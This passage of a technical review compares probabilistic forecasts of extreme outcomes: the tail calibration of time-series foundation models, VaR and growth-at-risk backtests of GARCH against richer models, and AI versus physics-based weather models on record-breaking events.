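| 95% | 2.7 | 2.9 | 9.2 | 18.3 |
| 99% | 0.9 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 12.8 |

Sundial's error at the 1% level is more than 15 times the nominal probability. Coverage cannot fall below zero, so an error this large means roughly 15% of outcomes were at or below its 1% quantile. About 13% exceeded its 99% quantile, and its 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

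Moirai-Base and Chronos-2 do much better, and according to the study, their errors shrink towards the tails. But the errors grow relative to the nominal probability. Moirai-Base is off by half the nominal probability at the 10% level and by all of it at the 1% level. An error of one percentage point at the 1% level could mean that extreme outcomes happen twice as often as forecast, or never.

Repeated values in the data can distort coverage at the lower quantile levels. At night, a perfect forecast of solar power puts all its probability on zero, so every outcome is at or below its 1% quantile and the coverage error is 99 points. At the 99% level the same effect adds only one point, so the upper tail is a more reliable test. Sundial is still the worst of the four at that level.

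These results almost reverse the CSig-MMD ranking. Sundial and Chronos have the worst coverage at 1% and 99%, but together they won 28 of the 48 CSig-MMD comparisons. Moirai has some of the best coverage but won only two. Only Chronos-2 does well on both measures. The two papers use different datasets and may use different model sizes, but other results also suggest that Sundial's distributions are too narrow. In the GIFT-Eval comparison by Meyer and colleagues, Sundial has the worst CRPS of the 18 foundation models, even though two of the others have less accurate medians.

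A path metric can miss this kind of overconfidence if it pools forecasts from many days, as CSig-MMD seems to. Suppose the grid operator's peak load has a standard deviation of 4 GW over the year, and a model can predict 80% of the variance. If the model forecasts the correct mean each day with no spread, its forecasts have a standard deviation of 3.6 GW. The pooled forecasts are distributed much like the pooled outcomes, even though almost every outcome falls outside that day's forecast range.

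Quantile heads and many parametric heads predict each time step separately, so an analyst has to join the steps into paths before applying a path metric. If the analyst draws each step independently, the paths will be too jagged even when every quantile is right.

### How output design limits the tail

A quantile head learns only the levels its developers choose. Meyer and colleagues trained t0-alpha on five levels, approximating the CRPS with a weighted sum of pinball losses. Each weight is the width of the range of levels that the quantile represents. The 10% quantile represents every level from 0 to 17.5%, and the 90% quantile every level from 82.5% to 100%. Training therefore gives the model no information about where its 1% or 99% quantile should be. This limit comes from the choice of levels rather than the quantile head itself, since Chronos-2 also has a quantile head and its 1% and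 99% quantiles are off by only about one point.

t0-alpha also compresses large values before computing the loss, with an inverse hyperbolic sine that Chronos-2 made popular. A value 10 standard deviations from the mean becomes 3.0, and one 100 standard deviations away becomes 5.3. An increasing transformation preserves the order of outcomes, so the best forecast for each quantile stays the same. But very large misses have less influence on training, which may matter when the model cannot fit every case.

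A parametric head can give a quantile at any level, but the chosen family determines the shape of the tail. Suppose outcomes follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, and a developer fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood. The fitted distribution has the correct variance but is too wide in the body, so its 80% interval contains 86% of outcomes. It is also too thin in the far tail, where 1.5% of outcomes exceed its 99% quantile and 0.6% exceed its 99.9% quantile, six times the nominal rate.

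Adler and colleagues found the first half of this pattern when they trained different heads on the same foundation models. Normal heads were consistently too wide and had the largest calibration errors, while quantile, Student's t and mixture heads performed about equally well. They evaluated only levels between 10% and 90%, where a normal distribution's thin tail would not show.

Other models produce samples. Chronos-T5 divides the range of values into 4,096 bins and draws from them, so no sample can lie beyond the outermost bin. The number of samples also matters. If a forecast is correct, the outcome is equally likely to take any rank among the samples, so it falls below the lowest of 20 samples one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. An analyst needs about 100 samples for the lowest to be a reasonable estimate of the 1% quantile, and more for that estimate to be stable. The coverage errors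 above use 500 samples from each of the three sampling models, so too few samples cannot explain Sundial's 15-point error.

Long forecasts add another limit because many models produce them in blocks, appending each block to the history before forecasting the next. Appending only the median discards the block's uncertainty. Moirai 2.0 keeps part of it by continuing from each quantile separately, and the foundation model Toto continues from many random draws. Adler and colleagues found that random draws gave better-calibrated forecasts than separate quantiles, but both methods gave intervals that were too narrow, especially with short blocks. Beyond 1,024 steps, t0-alpha continues from its five quantiles and reduces the results to five quantiles again after each block, so no path starts from an outcome below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile.

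Recalibration after training can correct much of the error if it uses data from the tail. The calibration study fitted corrections on the earliest 20% of forecast windows and tested them on later ones. Isotonic recalibration replaces each stated level with the coverage observed in the past, while Platt scaling fits a smooth curve through the observed coverages. The table gives the four models' average coverage error in percentage points.

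| Correction | Levels used for fitting | Error at 1% | Error at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| Isotonic | 1% to 99% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Platt | 1% to 99% | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Isotonic | 10% to 90% | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| Platt | 10% to 90% | 3.9 | 2.7 |

When the fit covers only levels from 10% to 90%, the isotonic method applies the correction for the 10% quantile to everything below it, which makes the tail worse. If 20% of past outcomes fell below a model's 10% quantile and 20% fell above its 90% quantile, the isotonic method would relabel both its 1% and 10% quantiles as the 20% quantile. Platt scaling, which assumes a straight line between the log-odds of the stated and observed levels, would relabel the 1% quantile as the 5.2% quantile. That is usually a better guess, but it extrapolates beyond the levels used in the fit. An analyst who needs the 1% or 99% quantile should include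 those levels in the fit whenever the model can supply them and there are enough past forecasts to measure their coverage.

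## Simple and complex models for financial and economic extremes

Banks and economic forecasters also predict extreme quantiles, and their usual simple model is GARCH, a short equation for how volatility changes. In a ten-year test on stock-market losses, GARCH had the best tail score when its tail came from extreme value theory, but when it used a Student's t distribution, losses exceeded its predicted quantiles far too often. Studies of economic growth conflict on whether GARCH performs as well as more complex models. For electricity prices, the models that score best on the CRPS also score best in the tail. Many of these results depend on a few extreme outcomes.

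### Value-at-risk, expected shortfall and growth-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed with a small stated probability. For example, the one-day VaR at the 99% level is the 99% quantile of tomorrow's loss. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR. In *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves*, Chaouch and Bouchentouf (2026) point out that the Basel rules link banks' capital requirements to both measures.

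Growth-at-risk applies the same idea to a whole economy, using a low quantile of future GDP growth, usually the 5% quantile. Bini and Mueck (2021), in *Why is Growth at Risk?*, trace the concept to Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone and credit the International Monetary Fund with popularizing it. The standard method is quantile regression, which estimates the quantile as a linear function of indicators of financial conditions, such as credit spreads, by minimizing the pinball loss.

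The pinball loss can grade forecasts of VaR and growth-at-risk. No score elicits ES alone, but Fissler and Ziegel found scores that elicit VaR and ES together. For a loss L, a forecast VaR of V, a forecast ES of E and a tail probability p, one version is

(L − V)⁺ / (pE) + V/E + ln E − 1,

where (L − V)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds VaR, or zero if it does not.

### How GARCH forecasts a tail

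Large price movements tend to follow large price movements. GARCH(1,1) describes this with three numbers:

σ²ₜ = ω + α r²ₜ₋₁ + β σ²ₜ₋₁.

Here σ²ₜ is today's forecast variance, and rₜ₋₁ is yesterday's return minus its mean. α sets how much a new shock changes the forecast, β sets how slowly the effect of old shocks fades, and ω keeps the variance from shrinking to zero.

*Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* (2024) fixes α = 0.06 and β = 0.94 in one model. With these values and ω set to zero, if yesterday's forecast standard deviation was 1% and the market then fell by 5%, today's variance is 0.06 × 25 + 0.94 × 1 = 2.44, so the standard deviation rises to 1.56%.

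Ignoring the small average return, VaR is this standard deviation times a multiple that depends on the assumed distribution. At the 99% level the multiple is 2.33 for a normal distribution and 2.65 for a Student's t with four degrees of freedom. The fall therefore raises the t-based VaR from 2.65% to 4.14%. A GARCH model that assumes a t distribution is called GARCH-t.

GARCH-EVT takes the multiple from the data instead:

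1. Fit GARCH and divide each past return by its forecast standard deviation.
2. Estimate the extreme value index ξ from the largest standardized losses.
3. Extrapolate from a moderate quantile to an extreme one, using the fact that the quantile of a heavy tail grows by a factor of about m^ξ when the exceedance probability falls by a factor of m.

Chaouch and Bouchentouf estimate an index of 0.297 for their own model's standardized losses. With that value, the 99.5% quantile is about 2.0 times the 95% quantile (10^0.297), compared with 1.6 times for a normal distribution.

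### How many exceedances a verdict needs

An analyst who tests VaR forecasts usually starts by counting exceedances. If n forecasts with exceedance probability p produce x exceedances, the unconditional coverage test computes

LR = 2 [x ln(x/(np)) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/(1 − p))].

The test rejects the model at the 5% significance level if LR is above 3.84, but it has little power over a single year of 250 trading days. The table gives the chances for a model that claims a 1% exceedance rate, assuming days are independent.

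| True exceedance rate | Expected exceedances | Chance of four or fewer | Chance that the test rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 89% | 9% |
| 2% | 5 | 44% | 24% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 13% | 63% |

The test rejects a model if the year has no exceedances or at least seven. A bank whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should passes in about three years out of four. When the model is correct, most rejections come from years with no exceedances.

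Four years of data help considerably. With 1,000 days, a one-sided test that rejects at 16 or more exceedances has a false-alarm rate just under 5% and detects a true exceedance rate of 2% about 85% of the time. Growth-at-risk takes much longer to test, because only eight exceedances of the 5% quantile are expected in forty years of quarterly data. A similar test on that sample would detect a doubled rate about 75% of the time.

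A correct number of exceedances does not show that a model predicts high risk at the right times. The independence test checks whether an exceedance is more likely the day after another one, and the conditional coverage test combines this check with the count. The dynamic quantile test checks whether exceedances over the previous several days predict new ones. A useless forecaster can pass all of these tests by issuing an enormous VaR on a random 99% of days and a VaR far below any possible loss on the rest.

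Scores expose that trick, but comparing models by score takes more data than counting exceedances. Suppose daily losses follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom and a standard deviation of 1%. One model issues the correct 99% VaR, 2.65%, and another issues 2.12%, which losses exceed on 2% of days. The second model's average pinball loss is only 0.0023 percentage points higher, while the daily difference in loss has a standard deviation of 0.059. A Diebold–Mariano test needs about 2,700 days, nearly 11 years, before the average difference reaches two standard errors. The second model's excess exceedance rate reaches two standard errors after about 800 days. The score comparison takes longer because the expected pinball loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a moderate error in the quantile changes the number of exceedances noticeably but the loss very little.

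### Ten years of stock-market losses

Chaouch and Bouchentouf compare five models on an exchange-traded fund of US value stocks, over 2,229 days from February 2016 to February 2026. They refit each model every 20 observations, using the latest 1,000. Their own model, the most elaborate, uses the previous day's full minute-by-minute price curve to predict the mean and volatility of the next day's return, then extrapolates the tail as GARCH-EVT does. The others are GARCH-t, GARCH-EVT, a version of the curve model that uses only the previous day's return, and CAViaR, which updates the quantile directly from its own past value and the size of the latest return.

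The table gives the number of exceedances at the 99.5% level. Calm days have volatility below the median, and turbulent days are in the top fifth. The last column is the joint score for VaR and ES, where lower is better.

| Model | All days (11.1 expected) | Calm (5.6) | Normal (3.3) | Turbulent (2.2) | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price curve | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1.621 |
| Previous return only | 14 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 1.547 |
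| GARCH-t | 21 | 7 | 9 | 5 | 1.432 |
| GARCH-EVT | 14 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1.325 |
| CAViaR | 16 | 2 | 5 | 9 | not given |

GARCH-EVT has the best joint score and also leads at the 99% level. GARCH-t has nearly twice the expected number of exceedances, and the coverage test rejects it with a p-value of 0.008. Chaouch and Bouchentouf attribute this to the rigidity of a single Student's t multiple. The fund's returns are also skewed towards losses, which a symmetric distribution cannot represent. GARCH-t still has a better joint score than the price-curve model, even though the price-curve model passes the coverage test.

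The price-curve model's total of 12 exceedances is the most accurate, but only because its errors cancel. It has none on the 1,114 calm days, which would happen with a correct model about 0.4% of the time, and 12 on the other days, when 5.6 were expected. The total is also weak evidence that the four models that passed are accurate. With 2,229 days, the test accepts any count from 6 to 18, and a model would still pass about two times in three if losses exceeded its VaR 50% more often than they should.

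Chaouch and Bouchentouf argue that the price curve improves the timing of warnings, because the forecast can react to intraday turmoil before a large daily loss is recorded. On turbulent days, only their model passes both the conditional coverage and dynamic quantile tests. They also describe its exceedances as not too frequent, but their own coverage test rejects the count of six at the 5% level (p = 0.037). GARCH-EVT has three exceedances, close to the expected number, but fails the independence test (p = 0.010). One pair of exceedances on successive turbulent days produces exactly this p-value. The claim about timing is plausible, but a single pair of days is weak support for it.

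The joint scores also depend on only a few days. If the forecast ES is 4%, each percentage point by which a loss exceeds VaR adds 50 to that day's score. Summed over the decade, the gap between the two GARCH models is equivalent to about five percentage points of excess loss, which could come from one or two very bad days. Chaouch and Bouchentouf don't report a Diebold–Mariano test of the gap.

### Growth-at-risk in 24 countries

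Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared quantile regression with GARCH for 24 OECD countries. The quantile regressions used several proposed measures of downside risk, including each country's financial conditions index. The GARCH model, as Bini and Mueck describe it, predicts growth from its own previous value and lets the variance follow a GARCH(1,1) equation. The two methods performed similarly out of sample, and Brownlees and Souza conclude that GARCH(1,1) was, if anything, more accurate.

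A model that uses only past growth can do well because a bad quarter both lowers the expected growth of the next quarter and raises its variance. Suppose expected growth falls from 3% to 1% while the standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.7 points. With normal distributions, the 5% quantile drops from 0.5% to −3.4%, while the 95% quantile stays near 5.5%. Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, observe that research on growth-at-risk has relied on quantile regression and often focuses on evidence that downside risk varies more than upside risk. As the example shows, a symmetric distribution can reproduce that pattern if its mean falls when its variance rises.

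The comparison may have put quantile regression at a disadvantage, however, because many countries had no financial conditions index of their own. Brownlees and Souza filled the gaps with a global average. Among the 18 countries that Bini and Mueck took from the same data, ten had only the global average, four had a partly filled series and four had a complete one. When Bini and Mueck fed common factors from the financial data into a GARCH model, they found that financial conditions helped predict the 5% quantile, especially in times of distress. The weakness may therefore lie in how quantile regression uses the indicators.

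Later studies give richer models more credit:

- *Quantile VARs and Macroeconomic Risk Forecasting* (2025) tests a system of quantile regressions on 112 monthly US series over 40 years, up to 12 months ahead. It often beat three vector autoregressions by a significant margin, including one with GARCH and one with another form of changing volatility, and was almost never significantly worse. The gains were largest for certain groups of series, including the labour market.
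- *Investigating growth at risk using a multicountry nonparametric quantile factor model* (2024) pools 11 advanced economies in a model built from regression trees. It usually beat quantile models for single countries, though that comparison does not show whether it would beat GARCH.
- Adrian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine-learning Growth at Risk*, select predictors automatically from a large set of economic and financial series. They describe their method as competitive with random forests and volatility models.

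These results don't directly contradict Brownlees and Souza, because the data differ. Forty years of monthly data should contain about 24 exceedances of a 5% quantile, three times as many as quarterly data over the same period. Adrian and colleagues forecast monthly industrial production instead of quarterly GDP for this reason, after their simulations showed that automatic selection does poorly in the tail with few observations. More data in the tail seems to let a complex model catch up with simpler ones.

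Adding countries provides less evidence about the tail than the number of observations suggests. When 24 economies shrink in the same quarter, the 24 exceedances are worth closer to one independent observation than to 24. *Cross-sectional Dependence in Growth-at-Risk*, which reuses the data from Brownlees and Souza, finds that factors shared between countries lower growth-at-risk further in times of distress.

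### Electricity prices

*Learning the Probability Distributions of Day-Ahead Electricity Prices* (Hanus and Baruník, 2025) forecasts German hourly prices for 1,649 days from June 2019 to the end of 2023. The leading regression method, LEAR-QRM, fits linear models to four lengths of price history, from 56 to 1,456 days, and averages their point forecasts. It then uses quantile regression on the last 182 days to turn the average into 99 quantiles.

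The main competing model averages two neural networks. One predicts the four parameters of a Johnson's SU distribution, which allows skewness and heavy tails. The other predicts the probability that the price falls below each of 31 levels, without assuming a particular form for the distribution. The tail scores below cover quantile levels from 1% to 10% and from 90% to 99%. The percentages show how much higher or lower the neural average scored than LEAR-QRM, so a negative number favours the networks.

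| Period | LEAR-QRM, tail | Neural average, tail | Difference in the tail | Difference over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2019 to 2020 | 0.603 | 0.532 | −12% | −2% |
| 2021 | 1.819 | 1.950 | +7% | +14% |
| 2022 | 4.579 | 5.544 | +21% | +23% |
| 2023 | 1.949 | 2.204 | +13% | +18% |

Scoring the tail does not change the winner in any period, but it narrows the regression method's lead in all three years when that method was ahead and widens the networks' lead in the first period. If simpler models gained in the tail, we would expect the opposite.

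Over the whole test, LEAR-QRM's tail score, weighted by the number of days, was about 12% lower than the neural average's. The neural average was significantly better in the tail than every other competitor, but not better than LEAR-QRM. LEAR-QRM did better in the tail at most hours of the day, with significant differences mainly in the early morning. The networks may also have had a small advantage, because the average uses the best of four runs for each network. If Hanus and Baruník picked those runs by their test scores, the neural average's result is too favourable.

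They attribute the regression method's lead to the turmoil that followed the war in Ukraine. The networks were trained on four years of data and adapted slowly when prices shifted, whereas LEAR-QRM includes models fitted to only the last 56 and 84 days. The networks were more accurate in the calmer first period.

### What counts as a simple model

"Simple" can mean that a model has few fitted parameters, or that it fixes the shape of the tail in advance. These two properties do not always go together.

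| | Tail follows an assumed family or extrapolation formula | Quantiles or probabilities fitted without an assumed tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Few fitted numbers** | GARCH-t, GARCH-EVT | CAViaR, growth-at-risk by quantile regression |
| **Many fitted numbers** | Johnson's SU network | LEAR-QRM, network with 31 price levels |

LEAR-QRM is simple only in that its formulas are linear. For every hour of the day, each of its point forecasts can use about 250 inputs, although the fitting method discards many of them. It also assumes nothing about the tail, so its 1% quantile is estimated from 182 days, of which fewer than two should fall below it.

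An assumed tail can have the wrong shape, as with the output heads of neural forecasters. GARCH-t and GARCH-EVT use almost the same equation for volatility, and on the stock fund they differed mainly in the tail. GARCH-EVT still assumes that the tail follows a power law, but it estimates the power law's index from the largest losses alone, so ordinary days cannot distort that estimate.

*Forecasting stock return distributions around the globe with quantile neural networks* compares several versions of GARCH on 22-day returns, which helps separate the effect of the tail assumption from that of extra parameters. On the full sample of stocks, the average quantile loss was 0.02681 for GARCH(1,1) with a normal distribution and 0.02642 with a Student's t. GARCH(2,2), which adds two parameters to the volatility equation, scored slightly worse with a Student's t, at 0.02649. The best version on the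 full sample fixed α (the reaction to shocks) at 0.06, β at 0.94 and the degrees of freedom at four for every stock. Estimating these values instead gave similar results and was best for the more liquid stocks. The tail assumption therefore mattered more than extra parameters, though all the differences were under 2%. The study left out one quantile regression method that makes no distributional assumption, because it could not produce the extreme quantiles required.

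A large model can forecast volatility while a short formula supplies the tail. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) tested nine foundation models on the volatility of 50 stocks, currencies and futures. The benchmark was Log-HAR, a regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. Six of the nine models did not beat it on average at any horizon. Only the smallest, Tiny Time Mixers, which has under a million parameters, beat it at every horizon, and its lead one day ahead was just 1.6%.

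That ranking depends on how heavily the score penalizes forecasts that are too low. Brini's main score, QLIKE, assigns a loss of 0.31 for forecasting half the true variance and 0.19 for forecasting double. Under squared error, which has no such asymmetry, several foundation models beat Log-HAR because they tended to forecast lower variances. A bank that used those lower forecasts to set its VaR would have more exceedances unless it raised the tail multiple.

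## Physics-based and AI weather models on record-breaking events

Weather forecasters have much more data on extremes than economists do, because a global model covers hundreds of thousands of places every day, but they still disagree about whether AI or physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better. A study published in April 2026 found that three AI models did well on average but forecast record-breaking events less accurately than the leading physics-based model. Two studies from October 2026 compared ensembles instead of single-valued forecasts and found that AI models were better at forecasting record temperatures, with mixed results for wind. Part of the disagreement comes from the reference data, the estimate of past weather that researchers treat as the truth.

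### HRES against three AI models

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi against HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. All four models predict a single value for each place and time rather than a distribution.

The AI models were trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, so Zhang and colleagues used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to set the records for each land grid cell and calendar month. For 2020, they counted 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so a single heatwave can produce many cases.

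Only about one in 1,100 temperature cases that year was record heat. Even if the squared errors on those cases were ten times the average, those cases would contribute less than 1% of the total squared error.

Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly every lead time. But for record-breaking events, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, with the largest gap in the first few days. The AI models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record.

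Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models behave as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. In their explanation, a neural network interpolates between past weather patterns, whereas the equations in a physics-based model still hold during record-breaking events.

Evaluating forecasts only when a record occurred can favour models that exaggerate extremes, so the study included other checks. One check selected cases in which both the physics-based model HRES and a version of the AI model GraphCast forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still had smaller errors. The main results also held for 2018.

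### Why a forecast of the mean looks too low

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) challenged the idea of a cap, as did Van Velthoven and colleagues the same month. Both groups point out that developers train single-valued AI models to minimize squared error, and that the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean of the possible outcomes. Such a forecast looks too low on record days even when it equals that mean exactly.

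Suppose that, given everything known two days ahead, the temperature on a given day follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1.5°C, and that the local record is 40°C. A perfect forecast of the mean is 38°C. The temperature breaks the record 9% of the time and averages 40.7°C when it does, so the forecast is on average 2.7°C too low on those days. On days above 42°C, it is on average 4.5°C too low. The error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though nothing limits the values the model can forecast.

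Forecasting the mean also explains why a model predicts too few records, and in the example it predicts none. The effect should grow with lead time, because the mean moves towards ordinary values as the future becomes less certain. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, FuXi forecast 1,096 cases of record wind two days ahead but only 38 ten days ahead, while HRES forecast 4,438 and 4,681. A fixed cap alone would not produce the fall in FuXi's count. But Pangu-Weather's count rose slightly, from 1,344 to 1,452, so the pattern does not hold for every model.

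This argument does not fully explain HRES's lead. Wessel and colleagues say HRES has smaller errors on records because a single physical simulation does not shrink towards the mean. But if HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution in the example, its forecasts would still average 38°C on the days when the record fell, and its root mean squared error on those days would be 3.1°C, compared with 2.8°C for the mean forecast.

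HRES must therefore have some other advantage on records, such as better information about the day or a closer match to the reference data. Consistent with this, Wessel and colleagues found that HRES was above the mean of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on more than 80% of the heat records in 2022. A random member of a well-calibrated ensemble would be above the mean only about half the time.

### Converting single values into distributions

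Researchers can compare different types of forecast more fairly by converting them all into distributions in the same way. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) proposes fitting these distributions to each model's past forecasts and outcomes. The fit minimizes the average CRPS under the constraint that a higher forecast never produces a lower distribution. Because the fit depends only on the order of the forecasts, understating extremes doesn't worsen a model's score if it leaves that order unchanged.

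In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) applied this method to HRES and the same three AI models for 2020 and scored the results with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast and FuXi gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed as the threshold rose to record levels. The AI forecasts therefore contained useful information about extremes, even if their raw values were too moderate.

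The method measures potential rather than actual performance because it fits the distributions to the same 702 forecasts per grid point that it evaluates, so the fit already includes any records set in 2020. A weather service would have to fit the correction to earlier years, before those records were set.

### AI ensembles on record heat

Wessel and colleagues avoided the conversion by testing models that produce ensembles. They compared two AI models with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble, the IFS. WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, generates 56 members by gradually turning random noise into forecasts. WeatherNext 2 has 64 members, and its developers trained it on the CRPS.

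The test covered forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, up to five days ahead. Wessel and colleagues checked the forecasts against HRES-fc0, the estimate of current weather from which each HRES forecast starts. They counted a temperature as a record if it was above the ERA5 maximum for the same grid cell, month and hour from 1979 to 2017.

They also included a simple competitor, the physics ensemble after statistical post-processing. Weather services routinely correct raw forecasts in this way, because ensembles are often biased and too narrow near the ground. The correction replaces the ensemble with a normal distribution:

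mean = a + b × ensemble mean + seasonal adjustment,

variance = γ + δ × ensemble variance.

The seasonal adjustment has two coefficients, bringing the total to six fitted numbers for each grid cell and lead time. Wessel and colleagues estimated them from forecasts for 2018 and 2019. Suppose the raw ensemble has a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 1°C, and the record is 40°C. If the ensemble is normally distributed, the chance of breaking the record is 2.3%. If the fit doesn't change the mean but sets γ to 0.25 and δ to 2, the standard deviation becomes 1.5°C and the chance rises to 9%.

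The table shows results at a lead time of 72 hours, except for the last column, which gives the range over all lead times. The occurrence ratio is the number of observed records divided by the number of forecast records.

| Forecast | CRPS, improvement over raw IFS | Brier score for records, improvement over raw IFS | Occurrence ratio for records | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
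| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| Corrected IFS | 14% | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| Raw IFS | | | 1.48 | 39–45% |

Both AI models beat the raw physics ensemble on average and on records, and they forecast roughly the right number of records. The raw ensemble forecast too few, with 48% more observed than forecast.

The last column is easy to misread because it covers only days when a record fell. In the example with a 9% chance of a record, even a perfect ensemble would have 21% of records above all its members if it had 50 members, and 17% if it had 64. The raw ensemble's 39–45% still looks poor compared with the figure for the corrected version, which has almost the same number of members.

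At midday on 19 July 2022, the temperature in London was above every member of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast issued 12 hours earlier. The AI models, especially WeatherGen, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. In Brussels, however, the AI models at first forecast temperatures that were too high.

### How the simple correction fell behind

The corrected physics ensemble improved the CRPS by 14%, close to WeatherGen's 17%. The gap was wider on records, where the improvements were 14% and 21%. Post-processing also turned under-forecasting of records into over-forecasting. The corrected ensemble's occurrence ratio was 0.72, which means it forecast 39% more records than occurred.

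Wessel and colleagues suggest that the upper tail of the normal distribution is too heavy for record temperatures. Slightly too much spread in the forecast would have a similar effect. Suppose the true distribution is normal and the record lies two standard deviations above its mean, so the chance of breaking it is 2.3%. A forecast whose standard deviation is 8% too large gives a chance of 3.2%, so the occurrence ratio is 0.72. But the error raises the expected CRPS by only 0.14%.

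In this case, the average score therefore hid much of the difference in the tail, where the simpler method did worse. The four forecasts still ranked in the same order on the CRPS and on the Brier score for records. The differences between forecasts also varied by region. In South America, the corrected ensemble predicted records about as well as the AI models did, and in Australia, WeatherGen's improvement over the raw ensemble shrank to 1–2%.

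Measures computed only on observed records did not reveal the problem with the correction, because they leave out false alarms. On record days, the corrected ensemble's mean was about as accurate as the AI models' means, and the corrected ensemble had the fewest observed records that were higher than all of its members.

### Further beyond the record

Many new records exceed the old ones only slightly. To test more extreme cases, Van Velthoven and colleagues raised the threshold above the record in steps, measured in year-to-year standard deviations of the local monthly extreme. If a town's July maximum has a standard deviation of 1.5°C and its record is 40°C, a threshold two standard deviations above the record is 43°C.

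The comparison covered the IFS and four AI ensembles over land in 2022: WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. The records came from ERA5 for 1979 to 2021, and the forecasts were scored against ERA5 for 2022. The table gives the range of the four AI models' improvements over the IFS in threshold-weighted CRPS.

| Extreme and lead time | Threshold at the record | Threshold two standard deviations beyond |
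|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days | 18% to 34% | 55% to 62% |
| Heat, 10 days | 2% to 10% | 26% to 46% |
| Cold, 2 days | 34% to 41% | 20% to 42% |

For heat, the AI models' lead grew with the threshold, whereas a cap would be expected to shrink it. But only 28 heat cases exceeded the highest threshold in the table, compared with 5,129 that exceeded the record, and neighbouring cases can belong to the same heatwave.

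Much of the growing lead comes from false alarms by the physics ensemble. Two days ahead, it forecast heat beyond the highest threshold more than eight times as often as such heat occurred. WeatherNext 2 avoided most of the resulting penalty, but its CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's on the 28 cases where such heat did occur. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but it is weak evidence that a model can predict the most extreme heat when it comes. The evidence for AI models is stronger for record cold, where all four had smaller losses than the IFS two days ahead on the 203 cases beyond the same threshold.

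Gains for wind were weaker. In forecasts two days ahead, with the threshold at the record itself, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble by 16% to 19%, while GenCast-mini was 29% worse. In forecasts ten days ahead, with the threshold two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were each about 5% worse than the physics ensemble. Only ArchesWeatherGen outperformed the ensemble at every lead time and every threshold up to that one.

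The wind results also show that the model with the best average score may not have the best score in the tail. In two-day forecasts, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast had a CRPS about 19% worse than the IFS over all wind cases, but both beat it on record wind.

### How the reference data change the ranking

ERA5 and HRES-fc0 are estimates that combine observations with a physics-based model. ERA5 uses an older version of the model on a grid of about 31 km, while HRES-fc0 uses a newer version at about 9 km. They often disagree about which cases are records. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, ERA5 contained 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

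In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against HRES-fc0, to avoid penalizing either side for differences between the datasets. But they also used ERA5 to decide which cases counted as records. Selecting cases by outcome in this way raised the target values for the AI models more than those for HRES.

Van Velthoven and colleagues separated these choices in their rerun for 2020. The table gives the root mean squared error of two-day forecasts for the records identified using ERA5, in °C for heat and metres per second for wind.

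| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against HRES-fc0 | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against HRES-fc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, every AI model beats HRES when forecasts are scored against ERA5, but HRES beats every AI model when they are scored against HRES-fc0. The forecasts and selected cases are the same in both columns, so only the choice of reference data reverses the ranking. Zhang and colleagues' convention compares HRES's 0.87 with GraphCast's 1.42. The ranking also reverses in cases selected because both GraphCast and HRES forecast record heat, so selecting cases by outcome does not cause the reversal.

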